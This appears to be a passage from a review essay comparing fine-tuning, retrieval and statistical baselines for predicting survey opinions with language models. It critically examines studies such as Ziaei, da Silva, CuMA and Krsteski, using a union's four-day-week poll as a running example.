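Researchers who fine-tune a model on survey answers often report how many individual answers it then predicts correctly. That score can rise because the model has learned about the group, or because it has started giving everyone the same answer. With the union's 50/30/20 split on the four-day week, a model that has no information to distinguish members is right half the time if it answers "in favour" for everyone. If it draws answers in the true proportions, it is right only 38% of the time (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²), even though its answers as a whole match the members' split.

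### More correct answers, less disagreement

Ziaei measured both accuracy and spread, using World Values Survey answers from twelve countries. Ziaei trained models on 15 questions and tested them on six others, about the importance of family, women as political leaders, confidence in religious institutions and in government, and whether homosexuality and wife-beating are justifiable. The prompt described each respondent's age, sex, country, religion, trust in other people and general values.

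The study compared three training methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce each respondent's answer. DPO trains it to prefer that answer to someone else's different answer to the same question. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model produces eight answers to each prompt, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Ziaei tried two scoring rules for GRPO. One rewarded exact matches, and the other rewarded answers according to how common they were in the respondent's country.

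| Model and training | Answers matched | Wasserstein distance | Spread retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 70B, before survey training | 49.7% | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Tulu 3 70B, DPO | 57.9% | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, before survey training | 38.4% | 1.01 | 0.73 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, supervised | 52.9% | 0.89 | 0.68 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, DPO | 53.0% | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, GRPO for exact matches | 38.6% | 1.00 | 0.70 |
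| Qwen 3.5 9B, GRPO for common answers | 47.5% | 0.84 | 0.21 |

The distances are measured in steps on the answer scale, so they can exceed 1. They fell with supervised training and DPO, so the predictions moved closer to the real distributions overall even though they lost spread. The models had been putting their answers in the wrong place on the scale, and correcting that reduced the distances more than the lost spread increased them.

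The accuracy gains look smaller beside the simple rules described earlier. Always giving each question's most common answer is 52.6% accurate, so Qwen's rise of more than 14 points only brought it level with a rule that ignores the respondent. Tulu ended 5.3 points above that rule, but 5.3 points below the rule of giving each country's most common answer.

Tulu also lost far more spread in some countries than in others.

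| Country | Answers matched | Spread retained |
|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 60.9% | 0.11 |
| Ethiopia | 66.5% | 0.16 |
| Kenya | 51.7% | 0.25 |
| Indonesia | 68.2% | 0.28 |
| United States | 53.1% | 0.73 |
| United Kingdom | 53.5% | 0.87 |

The model gave the 660 Nigerian respondents nearly identical answers, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would conclude that it works better for Nigeria than for the United Kingdom. Qwen showed almost no such difference between Western countries and the rest, so the pattern depends on the model as well as on the training.

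### Most of the loss came before survey training

Tulu 3 is an open model built on Llama 3.1 70B. Its developers published a copy after each stage of post-training, so Ziaei could see when the spread disappeared. The Western countries in the table are Australia, Germany, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and the United States.

| Stage | Answers matched | Spread retained, Western countries | Spread retained, other countries |
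|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50.3% | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| Supervised instruction tuning | 51.2% | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| DPO on general preferences | 49.7% | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Reinforcement learning | 50.6% | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| DPO on survey answers (from the general DPO stage) | 57.9% | 0.76 | 0.33 |

The base model's answers varied too much, and by the same amount in both sets of countries. The first stage of post-training halved the overall spread and barely changed accuracy, but it created a gap between the two sets. Some of the drop in spread may come from the prompt, because the base model was given plain text to complete, while the later versions were given a chat. Survey training then widened the gap.

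The base model also had the smallest Wasserstein distance in the study, 0.52, compared with 0.55 for Tulu after survey training. The margins of error overlap widely, so this doesn't show that the base model was better, but it suggests that someone who wants a preference distribution should try training a base model. Ziaei did not do this.

The most extreme case is the question of whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife, answered on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). After survey training, Tulu answered 1 for all 1,544 respondents in the eleven countries where the survey included the question. The respondents' actual average was 3.44 in Kenya, 2.31 in Bangladesh and 2.23 in Nigeria. An organisation that relied on the model to plan work on domestic violence in Kenya would wrongly conclude that nobody there condones it.

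Ziaei attributes this to the model having learned the socially desirable answer. GPT-4o's results fit that explanation, since it also answered 1 every time without any survey training. But 1 is also the most common answer, matching about 79% of responses, so a model that maximised accuracy would also give it to everyone. Qwen, by contrast, kept all of the spread on this question after the same DPO training and matched only 62.8% of the answers.

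Identical answers from a model do less harm on questions where people nearly all agree. For example, every model lost most of the spread in answers about the importance of family, but close to 90% of respondents gave the same answer to that question.

### Does the training loss remove the spread?

Ziaei offers a mathematical reason for the loss. A short description X does not determine a person's answer Y, and the paper states that under cross-entropy, the usual training loss, the best predictor converges to E[Y | X], the average answer of people who fit the description. Averages vary less than individuals do:

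Var(E[Y | X]) ≤ Var(Y)

The inequality is correct, but the prediction that minimises cross-entropy is the whole distribution of answers, not the average. Cross-entropy equals the forward KL divergence used to train on SubPOP plus a constant that the model can't affect, so it is smallest when the model's probabilities match the shares of people who choose each answer. The average minimises squared error. For the union's members, with the options numbered 1 to 3, the average would be 1.7, which none of them can give as an answer.

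A model with the right distribution can still produce answers with too little spread if one takes its most probable answer each time, which gives "in favour" for every member. Drawing answers at random from its probabilities keeps all the disagreement. Ziaei's main results use the most probable answer, so even a perfect model would have lost spread in them.

To show how much loss to expect, the paper estimates that a predictor giving the average answer for each description would retain about 0.31 of the spread, less than Tulu's 0.50. Tulu fell below the corresponding estimates for Nigeria (0.11 against 0.31), Ethiopia (0.16 against 0.38) and Kenya (0.25 against 0.33). Ziaei infers that the model ignored differences that the descriptions support. That may be so, but a predictor that picks the most common answer for each description can have much less spread than one that reports averages,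 and it has none if the most common answer is 1 for every description.

Picking the most probable answer can't fully explain the loss of spread. Ziaei also varied the temperature, which controls how randomly a model's answers are drawn. At 0 the model gives its most probable answer, and at 1 it draws answers according to its probabilities. Going from 0 to 1 changed only 3.7% of Tulu's answers and raised the spread retained from 0.50 to 0.51. For Qwen after DPO, it changed 7.1% of answers and raised the spread retained from 0.62 to 0.65. The distance to the human distributions barely changed for either model.

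Tulu must therefore have put an average of about 96% of its probability on one answer, although that answer was right only 58% of the time. Its probabilities were far too concentrated for sampling to restore the disagreement.

This doesn't rescue the argument about cross-entropy, because Ziaei ran the temperature test only on the two models trained with DPO, and DPO has a different optimum. Take a yes-or-no question on which people with the same description split 60/40. "Yes" is then the preferred answer in 60% of the training pairs. The DPO loss given earlier is smallest when training has multiplied the model's original odds of "yes" over "no" by

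(0.6 / 0.4)^(1/β)

Ziaei set β to 0.05, which makes the exponent 20 and the factor about 3,300. One pass through the data probably leaves the model well short of that factor. The training still pushes it towards near-certainty, whereas cross-entropy would settle at 60/40. Tulu's earlier post-training had probably already concentrated its probabilities.

The GRPO reward for common answers has a similar flaw. It divides each answer's share by the share of the most common one. In the union, "in favour" would score 1, "undecided" 0.6 and "against" 0.4. A model that answered in the true proportions would average 0.76, while one that always answered "in favour" would score 1. The reward is calculated from the real distribution but encourages the model to give only the most common answer, and Qwen's spread fell to 0.21.

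The supervised Qwen model is the only one in the study trained with cross-entropy on survey answers. Among the runs that clearly raised accuracy, it lost the least spread, and always taking its top answer could explain that loss. Sampling from it at temperature 1 would test this directly.

### Putting some of the spread back

Ziaei tried a fix that needs no further training. For each simulated respondent, a program sent the question to the survey-trained Tulu with 95% probability and otherwise to Qwen, which had no survey training. On 8,005 answers not used to choose that percentage, the spread retained rose from 0.51 to 0.62, the distance fell from 0.54 to 0.51 and accuracy dropped from 58.3% to 57.0%. For Nigeria, the spread retained rose from 0.13 to 0.36, which still leaves out most of the disagreement there.

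Any source of varied answers would raise the spread, so 0.62 alone is weak evidence of a repair. The small fall in distance is more informative. But the program assigned respondents to Qwen at random, and the untrained Qwen matched only 39% of answers, so the extra variation is not a reliable guide to which respondents disagree.

Another option is to ask the model to give a probability for every answer. Ziaei did this in a separate test with GPT-4o, which had no survey training, and used a program to draw answers from those probabilities.

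| GPT-4o's method | Answers matched | Wasserstein distance | Spread retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer per respondent | 51.2% | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Answer as a random member of the population | 45.2% | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| State probabilities, then draw | 39.5% | 0.57 | 1.34 |

The model came closest to the real distribution of answers when it stated probabilities, which agrees with Meister and colleagues' finding that models describe a group better than they simulate it. On wife-beating, the share of the real spread that the model retained rose from 0 to 1.02. On the importance of family, where nearly everyone agrees, it rose from 0 to 2.02, so the model's answers now showed more disagreement than people's do. The lower accuracy is not a reason to reject the method, because sampling answers from even a perfect distribution matches fewer individuals than always giving the most common answer.

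### Do the right groups differ?

A model can produce widely varied answers overall and still assign them to the wrong people. Da Silva and colleagues designed a score to detect this. They divided World Values Survey respondents from Australia, Germany, Mexico, Russia and the United States into up to 687 groups by country, survey year, sex, age, education, employment and marital status. They compared each group's real answers with a model's predictions on happiness, political ideology, religious attendance and social trust.

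The score has three components, each between 0 and 1:

- Accuracy is 1 minus the average Wasserstein distance between a group's real and predicted distributions.
- Adaptability compares how far apart the groups are. It divides the median distance between pairs of groups in the model's predictions by the median distance in the survey, and inverts the result if it exceeds 1.
- Structure is the rank correlation between the two sets of distances. It is high when the pairs of groups that differ most in the survey also differ most in the predictions, and negative correlations count as 0.

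The overall fidelity score is the cube root of the product of its three components, so it is zero if any component is zero. Suppose 80% of the union's nurses, 50% of its porters and 20% of its clerks favour a four-day week. All the predictions below match the average across the three groups, 50%.

| Predicted support: nurses / porters / clerks | Accuracy | Adaptability | Structure | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
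| 50 / 50 / 50 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60 / 50 / 40 | 0.87 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.66 |
| 50 / 80 / 20 | 0.80 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 / 50 / 80 | 0.60 | 1 | 1 | 0.84 |

The first prediction misses the differences between groups and the third gives them to the wrong groups, yet both have an accuracy of 0.80. The prediction in the last row swaps the nurses and the clerks completely, but it gets the highest fidelity in the table because the distances between groups are unchanged. This is a weakness of the fidelity score, so anyone who uses it should also look at accuracy and at the predictions for each group.

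Across 164 combinations of model, question and method of obtaining answers, median accuracy was 0.83 but median structure was only 0.06. Structure was the lowest component in 159 of the combinations. The pooled baseline has a fidelity of zero because it gives every group the same prediction, yet it matched or beat the models' accuracy in 157 cases.

Greater variation between groups was usually not more realistic. Of 52 combinations using models without survey training, nine exaggerated the differences between groups, and only one of those nine had a structure correlation above 0.1. Recent models had the same problem, though results varied a lot by question. GPT-5.6 Terra's fidelity ranged from 0.27 for political ideology to 0.73 for religious attendance.

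### Training towards one answer per country

The Mexican fine-tuning mentioned earlier was part of da Silva and colleagues' wider test of whether a popular training recipe improves fidelity. The recipe, from *CultureLLM* (2024), starts with a culture's answers to World Values Survey questions, generates reworded versions of each question with the same answer, and fine-tunes a separate model for each culture. The rewording adds training examples but no new information about the culture's opinions.

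For Mexico, the researchers used 50 survey questions and 1,000 rewordings. They trained German and Mexican versions of six open models, ranging from about 2 billion to 31 billion weights, and compared each version with its original on the four test questions, which were not in the training data. The table summarises 48 comparisons for each country.

| Result | German training | Mexican training |
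|---|---|---|
| Comparisons in which fidelity rose / fell | 21 / 23 | 19 / 23 |
| Average change in fidelity, all five countries | −0.024 | −0.014 |
| Average change in fidelity, target country | −0.021 | −0.010 |
| Average change in match with the target country's average answer | −0.084 | +0.038 |
| Median adaptability in the target country | 0.75 → 0.50 | 0.62 → 0.42 |
| Average change in structure in the target country | 0.000 | −0.004 |

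Neither version improved fidelity on average. The average declines are small and individual models moved in both directions, which suggests that the training had no consistent effect on the overall score. Adaptability fell more clearly. After training, the models made more similar predictions for Germans of different ages and circumstances, and likewise for Mexicans. German training even moved the models away from the average German answer.

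The choice of training target probably explains much of this. The training data give one answer per question for the whole country, so cross-entropy trains the model to reproduce a distribution with no disagreement. A union that trained a model only on "members support the four-day week" should expect the same result, however well the training worked.

In a smaller test, da Silva and colleagues compared training targets on one model, Qwen3-VL-2B-Thinking. Besides the two CultureLLM-style versions, they trained one version on country-level answer distributions and another on SubPOP. The table gives medians over eight combinations of question and answering method.

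| Training | Fidelity | Match with the average answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.259 | 0.842 |
| One German answer per question | 0.164 | 0.827 |
| One Mexican answer per question | 0.093 | 0.841 |
| Countries' answer distributions | 0.330 | 0.883 |
| SubPOP | 0.167 | 0.843 |

Training on country distributions did best, but it raised fidelity in only three of the eight combinations and lowered it in three. Its training data also included the happiness and trust questions for four of the five countries tested, an advantage the other versions did not have.

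Fine-tuning on SubPOP lowered fidelity in six of eight combinations, which is surprising because SubPOP is the only one of these data sets that shows how groups within a country differ. Both improvements were for religious attendance, the test topic that SubPOP covers best. But SubPOP describes Americans by one trait at a time, while the test described people in five countries by several traits at once. The result is evidence that such training doesn't automatically carry over to other populations. We can infer little from it about how well a model trained on a union's branches would predict those same branches.

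The wider study has limits too. It covers four questions from one survey, and all the prompts and training text were in English.

### Adding descriptions of behaviour

Survey answers contain little detail about how a culture's norms work in practice, and one proposed remedy is to train on text that shows this. Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested the idea in *From Surveys to Narratives* for ten cultures, including Arabic, Bengali, Korean and Turkish. Following CultureLLM, they trained a separate set of LoRA weights, called an adapter, for each culture. Some adapters were trained only on survey data, and others also on Wikipedia articles, the NORMAD stories about acceptable behaviour, or both.

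The test task was to judge whether messages in each culture's language were offensive. If the adapters had learned something specific to their cultures, the Korean adapter, for example, should do best on the Korean messages. The researchers divided each adapter's score on its own culture by the best score any adapter achieved there, then averaged the results to get a distinctiveness score. A score of 1 means every culture's own adapter performed best on it.

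| Training data | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Survey and Wikipedia | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Survey and NORMAD | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Survey, Wikipedia and NORMAD | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.86 |

Adilazuarda and colleagues conclude that narratives consistently make the adapters more distinct. Their figures support this only for survey data combined with NORMAD. Adding Wikipedia removed the gain, and two of the three models ended below their survey-only scores. Greater distinctiveness also didn't reliably improve judgments. With NORMAD, Llama's F1 score on the offensiveness task (a measure that combines precision and recall) rose from 29.6 to 40.9, but Gemma's rose by less than a point and Qwen's fell slightly.

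Some gains on this kind of test come from learning the answer format rather than learning about culture. Survey training raised the base version of Llama from 23.8 to 27.2 on the offensiveness task, but it also cut the share of unusable replies from 20.1% to 14.7%. The survey questions have a fixed set of answers, so training on them teaches a model to answer in the requested format. A before-and-after comparison should therefore report unusable replies separately.

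The same problem complicates the evidence that cultural training damages general knowledge. Adilazuarda and colleagues tested for this damage with MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. The post-trained Llama scored 45.4 before survey training and an average of 42.8 after it. The base version's scores after training ranged from 19.7 with the Turkish adapter to 48.7 with the Bengali one, and there is no obvious reason why training on Turkish opinions would reduce academic knowledge more than training on Bengali opinions.

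After training on NORMAD alone, Gemma scored 8.1, far below chance for questions with four options. The researchers suggest that the adapters had become worse at following instructions, which is more plausible than a loss of that much knowledge. After training on both NORMAD and the survey, Llama scored 50.4 and Gemma 55.2, both higher than after training on the survey alone. Either problem harms users, but a developer can fix a formatting problem much more easily than restore lost knowledge.

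### Separate adapters for different groups

Another repair changes the model's structure. When one set of weights learns from groups with opposing views, an example from one group can undo what the model learned from the other. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CUMA*, propose giving the groups partly separate weights. Their system, CuMA, adds eight LoRA adapters to a fixed model. A small network called a router reads the current text along with a numerical representation of the user's profile, such as age, country and religion, and selects two adapters for each token. If h is the input to a layer with fixed weights W, the output is

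Wh + g₁B₁A₁h + g₂B₂A₂h

where BᵢAᵢ is a selected adapter and gᵢ is the weight that the router gives it. The adapters have no assigned groups. The router learns during training which profiles should share them, and an extra term in the loss discourages it from sending everything to the same few.

The router does separate people when their values matter. Different demographic groups shared 76.4% of their adapters on average for the same mathematics problem, but 18.2% for World Values Survey questions.

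The table gives results for Qwen3-8B on these survey questions. The distance is again a Wasserstein distance, but it isn't comparable with Ziaei's.

| Method | Answers matched | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Persona prompt | 34.9% | 0.286 |
| One LoRA adapter | 40.1% | 0.270 |
| Training all the model's weights | 45.5% | 0.223 |
| CuMA | 50.6% | 0.188 |
| CuMA, router without the profile | 47.1% | 0.197 |
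| CuMA, router without the profile or the balancing term | 45.3% | 0.266 |

CuMA improved both accuracy and distance, as DPO on survey answers did for Ziaei's models. The last two rows suggest that separating groups only partly explains this. Removing the profile from the router lowered accuracy by 3.5 points and barely changed the distance. Removing the balancing term as well raised the distance by 0.069, so much of the better match to people's distributions came from spreading the work over all eight adapters. Sun and colleagues do not report the accuracy of always choosing each country's most common answer, so the 50.6% is hard to judge.

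CuMA is meant to fix what its paper calls "mean collapse", described as a model trained on conflicting groups spreading its probability too widely and giving vague answers. Such a model's predictions had an entropy of 1.38, compared with 1.17 for CuMA. Ziaei measured nearly the opposite problem in Tulu, which put almost all its probability on one answer. Lower entropy is an improvement only if people with the same profile agree that much, and the CuMA paper gives no human figure for comparison. The reduced distance is better evidence that CuMA's predictions improved.

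The paper's proof that one set of weights must fail is also weaker than it appears, because it represents the model's output as a single bell curve, which has to peak between the answers of two opposing groups. A language model gives each answer its own probability, so it can give high probability to both ends of a scale. It can also give different answers for different groups when the prompt identifies them. Interference between groups may still make this harder to learn in practice, and CuMA's results are consistent with that.

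Sun and colleagues also tested written replies. GPT-4o preferred CuMA's replies to the original model's in 78.2% of comparisons on one data set and 76.8% on another. GPT-4o had supplied the reward during training, which could have inflated these figures, but versions trained on people's own choices did almost as well, at 77.5% and 74.5%. In a sample of 100 comparisons, five researchers preferred CuMA's replies 74% of the time. They judged whether a reply fitted the World Values Survey profile of the user's culture, so a reply that repeated a stereotype could have scored well, and no members of the groups took part.

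CuMA requires each user's profile, which people may not want to give, and it takes nearly three times as long as a single adapter to produce the first word. It also addresses conflict between groups, but the fifth of union members who oppose the four-day week are in the same group as those who support it. The CultureLLM-style models already had a separate adapter for each country, yet differences within Germany and Mexico still shrank.

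## How do retrieval, fine-tuning and simpler methods compare?

A union that has polled its members can put the results in a model's prompt, fine-tune a model on them, or use them without a language model. A fair comparison would give each method the same information about the members, use the same model for retrieval and fine-tuning, and score every method on the same unseen answers. It would also include a baseline without AI, such as the poll's own percentages. Few studies do all of this. For instance, Suh and colleagues put five worked examples in the prompt but fine-tuned on 3,229 questions, which could explain part of fine-tuning's advantage.

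### Voters' choices and a candidate's programme

During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, visitors to the website Brazucracia.org chose between pairs of policy proposals, most of them from the programmes of Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro. In the thesis *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) used 8,719 choices by 267 people among 67 proposals to test whether language models can predict what voters want. This part of the thesis first appeared in 2024, so the models it tested are old.

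Each training example described a person's political leaning, age, sex, education and location, and the model learned to predict which of two proposals the person chose. After training on half of the participants, Llama 2 7B correctly predicted 76.7% of the other half's choices and GPT-3.5 Turbo 70.4%, compared with 50% for guessing. Gudiño-Rosero also compared six models with a "bundle rule", which predicts that left-wing people always pick Lula's proposals and conservatives always pick Bolsonaro's. The models did better in 21 of 24 comparisons. The rule can't predict choices between two proposals from the same programme, where the models were right 65% to 77% of the time.

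The bundle rule is fairly easy to beat, though. A harder test would be a pooled baseline that always picks whichever proposal won more often among the first half of the participants.

The thesis then compares fine-tuning with retrieval, using GPT-3.5 Turbo for both. For retrieval, the model received a summary of the programme of the candidate who matched each participant's leaning. Gudiño-Rosero started with the real choices of 5%, 25% or 50% of the participants, added a model's predictions for some of the others, and calculated how often each proposal won. For the 5% sample, adding predictions from fine-tuned models raised the squared correlation with the whole group's win rates from about 0.30 to about 0.75. Fine-tuning matched the whole group better than retrieval did, especially with the two larger samples.

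But the fine-tuned model had learned from participants' choices, while the retrieval version had only a politician's programme. In the union, this would be like comparing a model trained on the members' poll with one given the leadership's manifesto. A larger sample also gave the fine-tuned model more choices to learn from, while the document stayed the same. Gudiño-Rosero concludes that fine-tuning represents people more accurately than added context does, but the result may only mean that people's own choices are better evidence than their candidate's programme. A matched test would put the same participants' choices in the prompt.

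### The same rubrics in the prompt and in training

*Group Preference Alignment* (Mondal, Stokes and colleagues, 2025) came closer to a matched test. It used logs of real conversations with Microsoft Copilot and with the chatbots in WildChat, a public data set. GPT-4o judged from users' follow-up messages whether they were satisfied, and inferred what they had liked or disliked. GPT-4o then compared two groups and kept the differences it rated as large, which form a rubric for each kind of task. The creative writing rubric, for example, records that US users prefer detailed narratives, while Chinese users prefer clear, structured summaries. If two groups don't differ on a task, the rubric is empty and the model answers as usual.

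One version of the method adds the group's rubric to the prompt. The other uses the rubrics to make training pairs. For each answer a user liked, a language model writes a worse alternative that follows the other group's rubric. For each answer a user disliked, the language model writes a better one that follows the rubric of the user's own group. DPO then trains a separate model for each group on these pairs.

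The table gives results for Llama 3 8B. GPT-4o, playing a member of the group, chose between two answers, and each cell shows the percentages of comparisons that the method named first won and lost.

| Group | Conversations | Rubric in prompt vs original model | Fine-tuned vs original model | Fine-tuned vs rubric in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice programmers | 5,800 | 65.8 – 25.0 | 71.3 – 25.9 | 63.1 – 36.6 |
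| Expert programmers | 2,200 | 57.1 – 42.0 | 53.2 – 40.6 | 53.1 – 38.4 |
| US users, creative writing | 8,000 | 45.5 – 53.5 | 55.0 – 26.5 | 85.5 – 14.0 |
| Chinese users, creative writing | 800 | 58.5 – 23.9 | 55.2 – 20.8 | 39.4 – 40.8 |

Fine-tuning won easily in the two groups with the most conversations and tied in the group with the fewest. Mondal and colleagues therefore recommend fine-tuning when data are plentiful and prompting when they are scarce. Their results for Chinese users, with 800 conversations, support this. A prompt with criteria that Llama made up for the group, without any data, beat the model fine-tuned on those conversations by 54.9% to 28.2%. The same prompt lost by 32.3% to 52.1% to one with a rubric based on the conversations.

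The four groups differ in many ways besides the amount of data, however, and the Chinese test set was small because it held only a tenth of the conversations. GPT-4o also helped write the rubrics and judge the answers, so the scores may favour answers that fit its own assumptions about novices or Chinese users. The published version's abstract reports that human evaluations also favoured the method. The rubrics mostly describe how people like an answer to be written, which is only a small part of what a union needs to know about its members.

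### Several methods with one small survey

*Beyond the Mean* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares several methods using a 2020 survey in which 1,466 South Koreans rated the accuracy of 36 claims about COVID-19, half of them false. Each method had access to data from the same 74 respondents and had to predict the ratings of the other 1,392 from their age, politics, thinking style and other traits.

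The table is about each person's discernment, which is their average rating of the true claims minus their average rating of the false ones. The last column shows how well the predictions reproduce how traits such as education are related to discernment, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Method | Distance from real distribution | Correlation with individuals' real scores | Match on the role of traits |
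|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with traits, all claims at once | 0.72 | 0.12 | 0.56 |
| Prompt with traits, one claim at a time | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.80 |
| Five of the 74 people as examples, all claims at once | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.51 |
| Five of the 74 people as examples, one claim at a time | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| LoRA, model writes its answer | 0.63 | 0.17 | 0.60 |
| LoRA, added classifier picks the answer | 0.17 | 0.37 | 0.85 |

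The better of the two fine-tuned models beat every prompt on these three measures, but the other did worse than a prompt that used no survey answers. The two models differ only in how they give their answer. The better one uses a small network on top of the language model (Qwen3-8B) to assign a probability to each option, instead of writing the answer as text. This difference in how the models answer had a larger effect than the choice between prompting and training. On a fourth measure, the average error in individuals' scores, asking about one claim at a time gave a slightly lower error than the better fine-tuned model (0.58 against 0.61).

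This comparison isn't fully matched either, since the prompts contained five people while the training data contained all 74. The result also rests on a single random draw of 74 people. A regression fitted to the same people would have shown whether the language model's general knowledge added anything to the survey.

### Using a small sample to correct the model

A small sample can also correct a model's predictions instead of training it. Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, tested a method called prediction-powered inference. The model predicts answers both for the people in the sample and for everyone else, and the estimate is

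people's average answer + λ × (model's average for everyone else − model's average for the people in the sample)

Suppose 50% of the 100 union members in a poll favour a four-day week, and the model predicts 60% for those members and 66% for the rest of the union. The number λ sets how much the estimate relies on the model. With λ at 0.5, the estimate is 50 + 0.5 × (66 − 60) = 53%. Only the difference between the two predictions affects the estimate, so it doesn't matter that the model's figure for the polled members is ten points too high. A standard rule sets λ from the sample, and when λ is zero the estimate is the poll result.

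Krsteski and colleagues tried this with 100 people on three survey questions, about diet, living standards and the Supreme Court. They used four small models, including GPT-4o mini. The table shows the average percentage error in the estimated mean, before and after correction. The last column shows how much larger the sample of 100 people would have to be to match the corrected estimate's precision without using a model.

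| Source of the predictions | Error before | Error after | Gain in sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on earlier rounds of the survey | 34.7% | 2.8% | 1.7% |
| Fine-tuned on SubPOP | 86.2% | 3.5% | 1.3% |
| Prompt with the person's traits | 55.6% | 4.3% | 4.0% |
| Prompt with a persona based on earlier answers | 50.8% | 5.4% | 6.9% |

The SubPOP figure is so high mainly because the diet question is far from anything in the training data. After correction, the choice between prompting and fine-tuning made little difference, because even the best method improved the estimate only about as much as seven extra respondents would have, on average (last column). The 100 people therefore supplied nearly all of the accuracy. When the researchers fixed λ at 1, so that the estimate relied fully on the model, it became less precise than an estimate from the human answers alone.

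They conclude that an organisation with few human answers should use most of them for correction rather than training when it wants to estimate an average or a percentage. Correction can't improve a model's advice or its predictions of what an individual member thinks. It can also make estimates slightly worse when a model is already accurate. In the Korean survey, the model given one prompt predicted an average rating of 2.02 for false claims, close to the true 2.04, and correction moved it to 2.11.

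### When an organisation already has the answers

Sometimes the organisation has already asked the question and only wants to know how particular kinds of people answered. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) compares four language models with simple statistical methods on this task. It uses ten questions from the US General Social Survey and 16 from the World Values Survey, covering 63 countries. The statistical methods learned from half of the respondents, and the researchers scored every method on people from the other half. The language models received a description of each person but no survey answers.

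The simplest method that used people's traits was a lookup table. It predicts the most common answer among people with the same traits, or among a broader group if too few people share those traits. The results table shows how often each method predicted a person's exact answer, using the better of two prompts for each language model.

| Method | US attitudes | World values |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 58.9% | 38.8% |
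| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58.9% | 27.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.7% | 26.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 58.2% | 26.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.9% | 18.2% |

On the US questions, logistic regression, a standard statistical method, reached 62.2%, more than any of the language models. On world values, every language model was at least 11 points behind the lookup table, and partial credit for near misses did not close the gap. The figures also overstate the smaller models' performance because they leave out unusable replies. On world values, these made up 40% of Haiku's replies and 85% of the small Llama's with the prompt that asked for probabilities.

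The language models were much better at predicting the overall distribution of answers, and when asked for probabilities, they came close to the real distributions on the US questions. But they exaggerated the differences between groups. For example, political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variation in the models' answers. When asked for single answers, Sonnet also identified the wrong group as the most extreme in half of the US comparisons and 72% of the others.

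This is compatible with the loss of spread that Ziaei measured. If a model gives every conservative one answer and every liberal another, its answers vary too little within each group and differ too much between groups. Da Silva and colleagues seldom found exaggerated differences, so the problem depends on which questions are asked and how.

The statistical methods had an advantage in this test because only they had seen survey answers. Chen, Zhu and Zheng also did not test retrieval or fine-tuning. But the test resembles the choice facing a union that has already polled its members on a four-day week. To find out what its nurses think, the union should look at the nurses' answers, or fit a regression if only a few nurses responded. Asking a language model to imagine a nurse would probably be less accurate, and nobody could check the answer without going back to the poll.

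A lookup table can't answer a question that the poll left out, draft a letter or suggest a compromise. Retrieval or fine-tuning could be worth the effort for these tasks, and the poll is still useful for checking the results.

### Drawing conclusions from the prompt and from the weights

A model that advises a union has to combine facts about the members, not just repeat them. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, compared how well Gemini 1.5 Flash combines facts when they are in its prompt and when it has learned them through fine-tuning. They used invented facts so that the model couldn't already know them, and both methods used the same documents.

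One test used descriptions of fictional celebrities. The training text might say that Daphne Barrington directed a certain film, and the test question would ask who directed it. With all the training text in the prompt, the model got nearly every question right. After fine-tuning on the same text, it got almost none right, because it chose names that had appeared as answers during training. Putting the text in the prompt also worked better than fine-tuning when the model had to combine two statements, such as "all glon are yomp" and "all troff are glon", into a third.

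The gap was smaller in a richer data set of 2,200 short articles about 110 invented categories modelled on real animals and objects. In that data set, other facts in the training text could help the model reach the same conclusion. When the training text contained only one fact about a category, both methods did poorly.

For the union, this suggests that a model fine-tuned on the sentence "the members keenest on a four-day week are the night nurses" might not reliably mention the four-day week when someone asks what night nurses want. It probably would if the sentence were in its prompt. The evidence is indirect, since Lampinen and colleagues tested one model, now superseded, on facts with one right answer. Predicting how opinion divides is a different skill, which may depend on many weak patterns across thousands of survey questions. Such patterns are easier to learn through training than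 to fit into a prompt.

The researchers also narrowed the gap by putting the documents in the model's prompt, asking it to write out rephrasings, reversals and other consequences, and adding these to the training data. Fine-tuning on the larger set did about as well as putting the documents in the prompt, and often better. The larger set presented the same facts in more of the forms that a question might take. A union that tries this should check the added sentences, because a wrong inference about its members would become training data too.

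### Practical differences

Accuracy is only one consideration. The table compares the two remedies with ordinary survey statistics on several others.

| | Retrieval | Fine-tuning | Survey table or regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data needed | One relevant poll or document can be enough | Often thousands of examples, and results with less are unpredictable | Answers to the question itself, from enough people in each subgroup |
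| When opinions change | Replace the document | Collect new examples and train again | Recalculate |
| Tracing an answer to its source | The system can show the passages it found, though the model may not have relied on them | There is no passage to show | Each figure comes from identifiable answers |
| Withdrawing a community's data | Delete the documents and any summaries made from them | Retrain without the data, or delete the adapter if it used only that community's data | Delete the answers and recalculate |
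| Cost | Low at first, then a search and a longer prompt for every question | High at first, then short prompts | Very low |
| Side effects | Can add stereotypes or spoil an answer that was already good | Can reduce disagreement and cause unusable replies | Leaves the model unchanged, but can't answer new questions |

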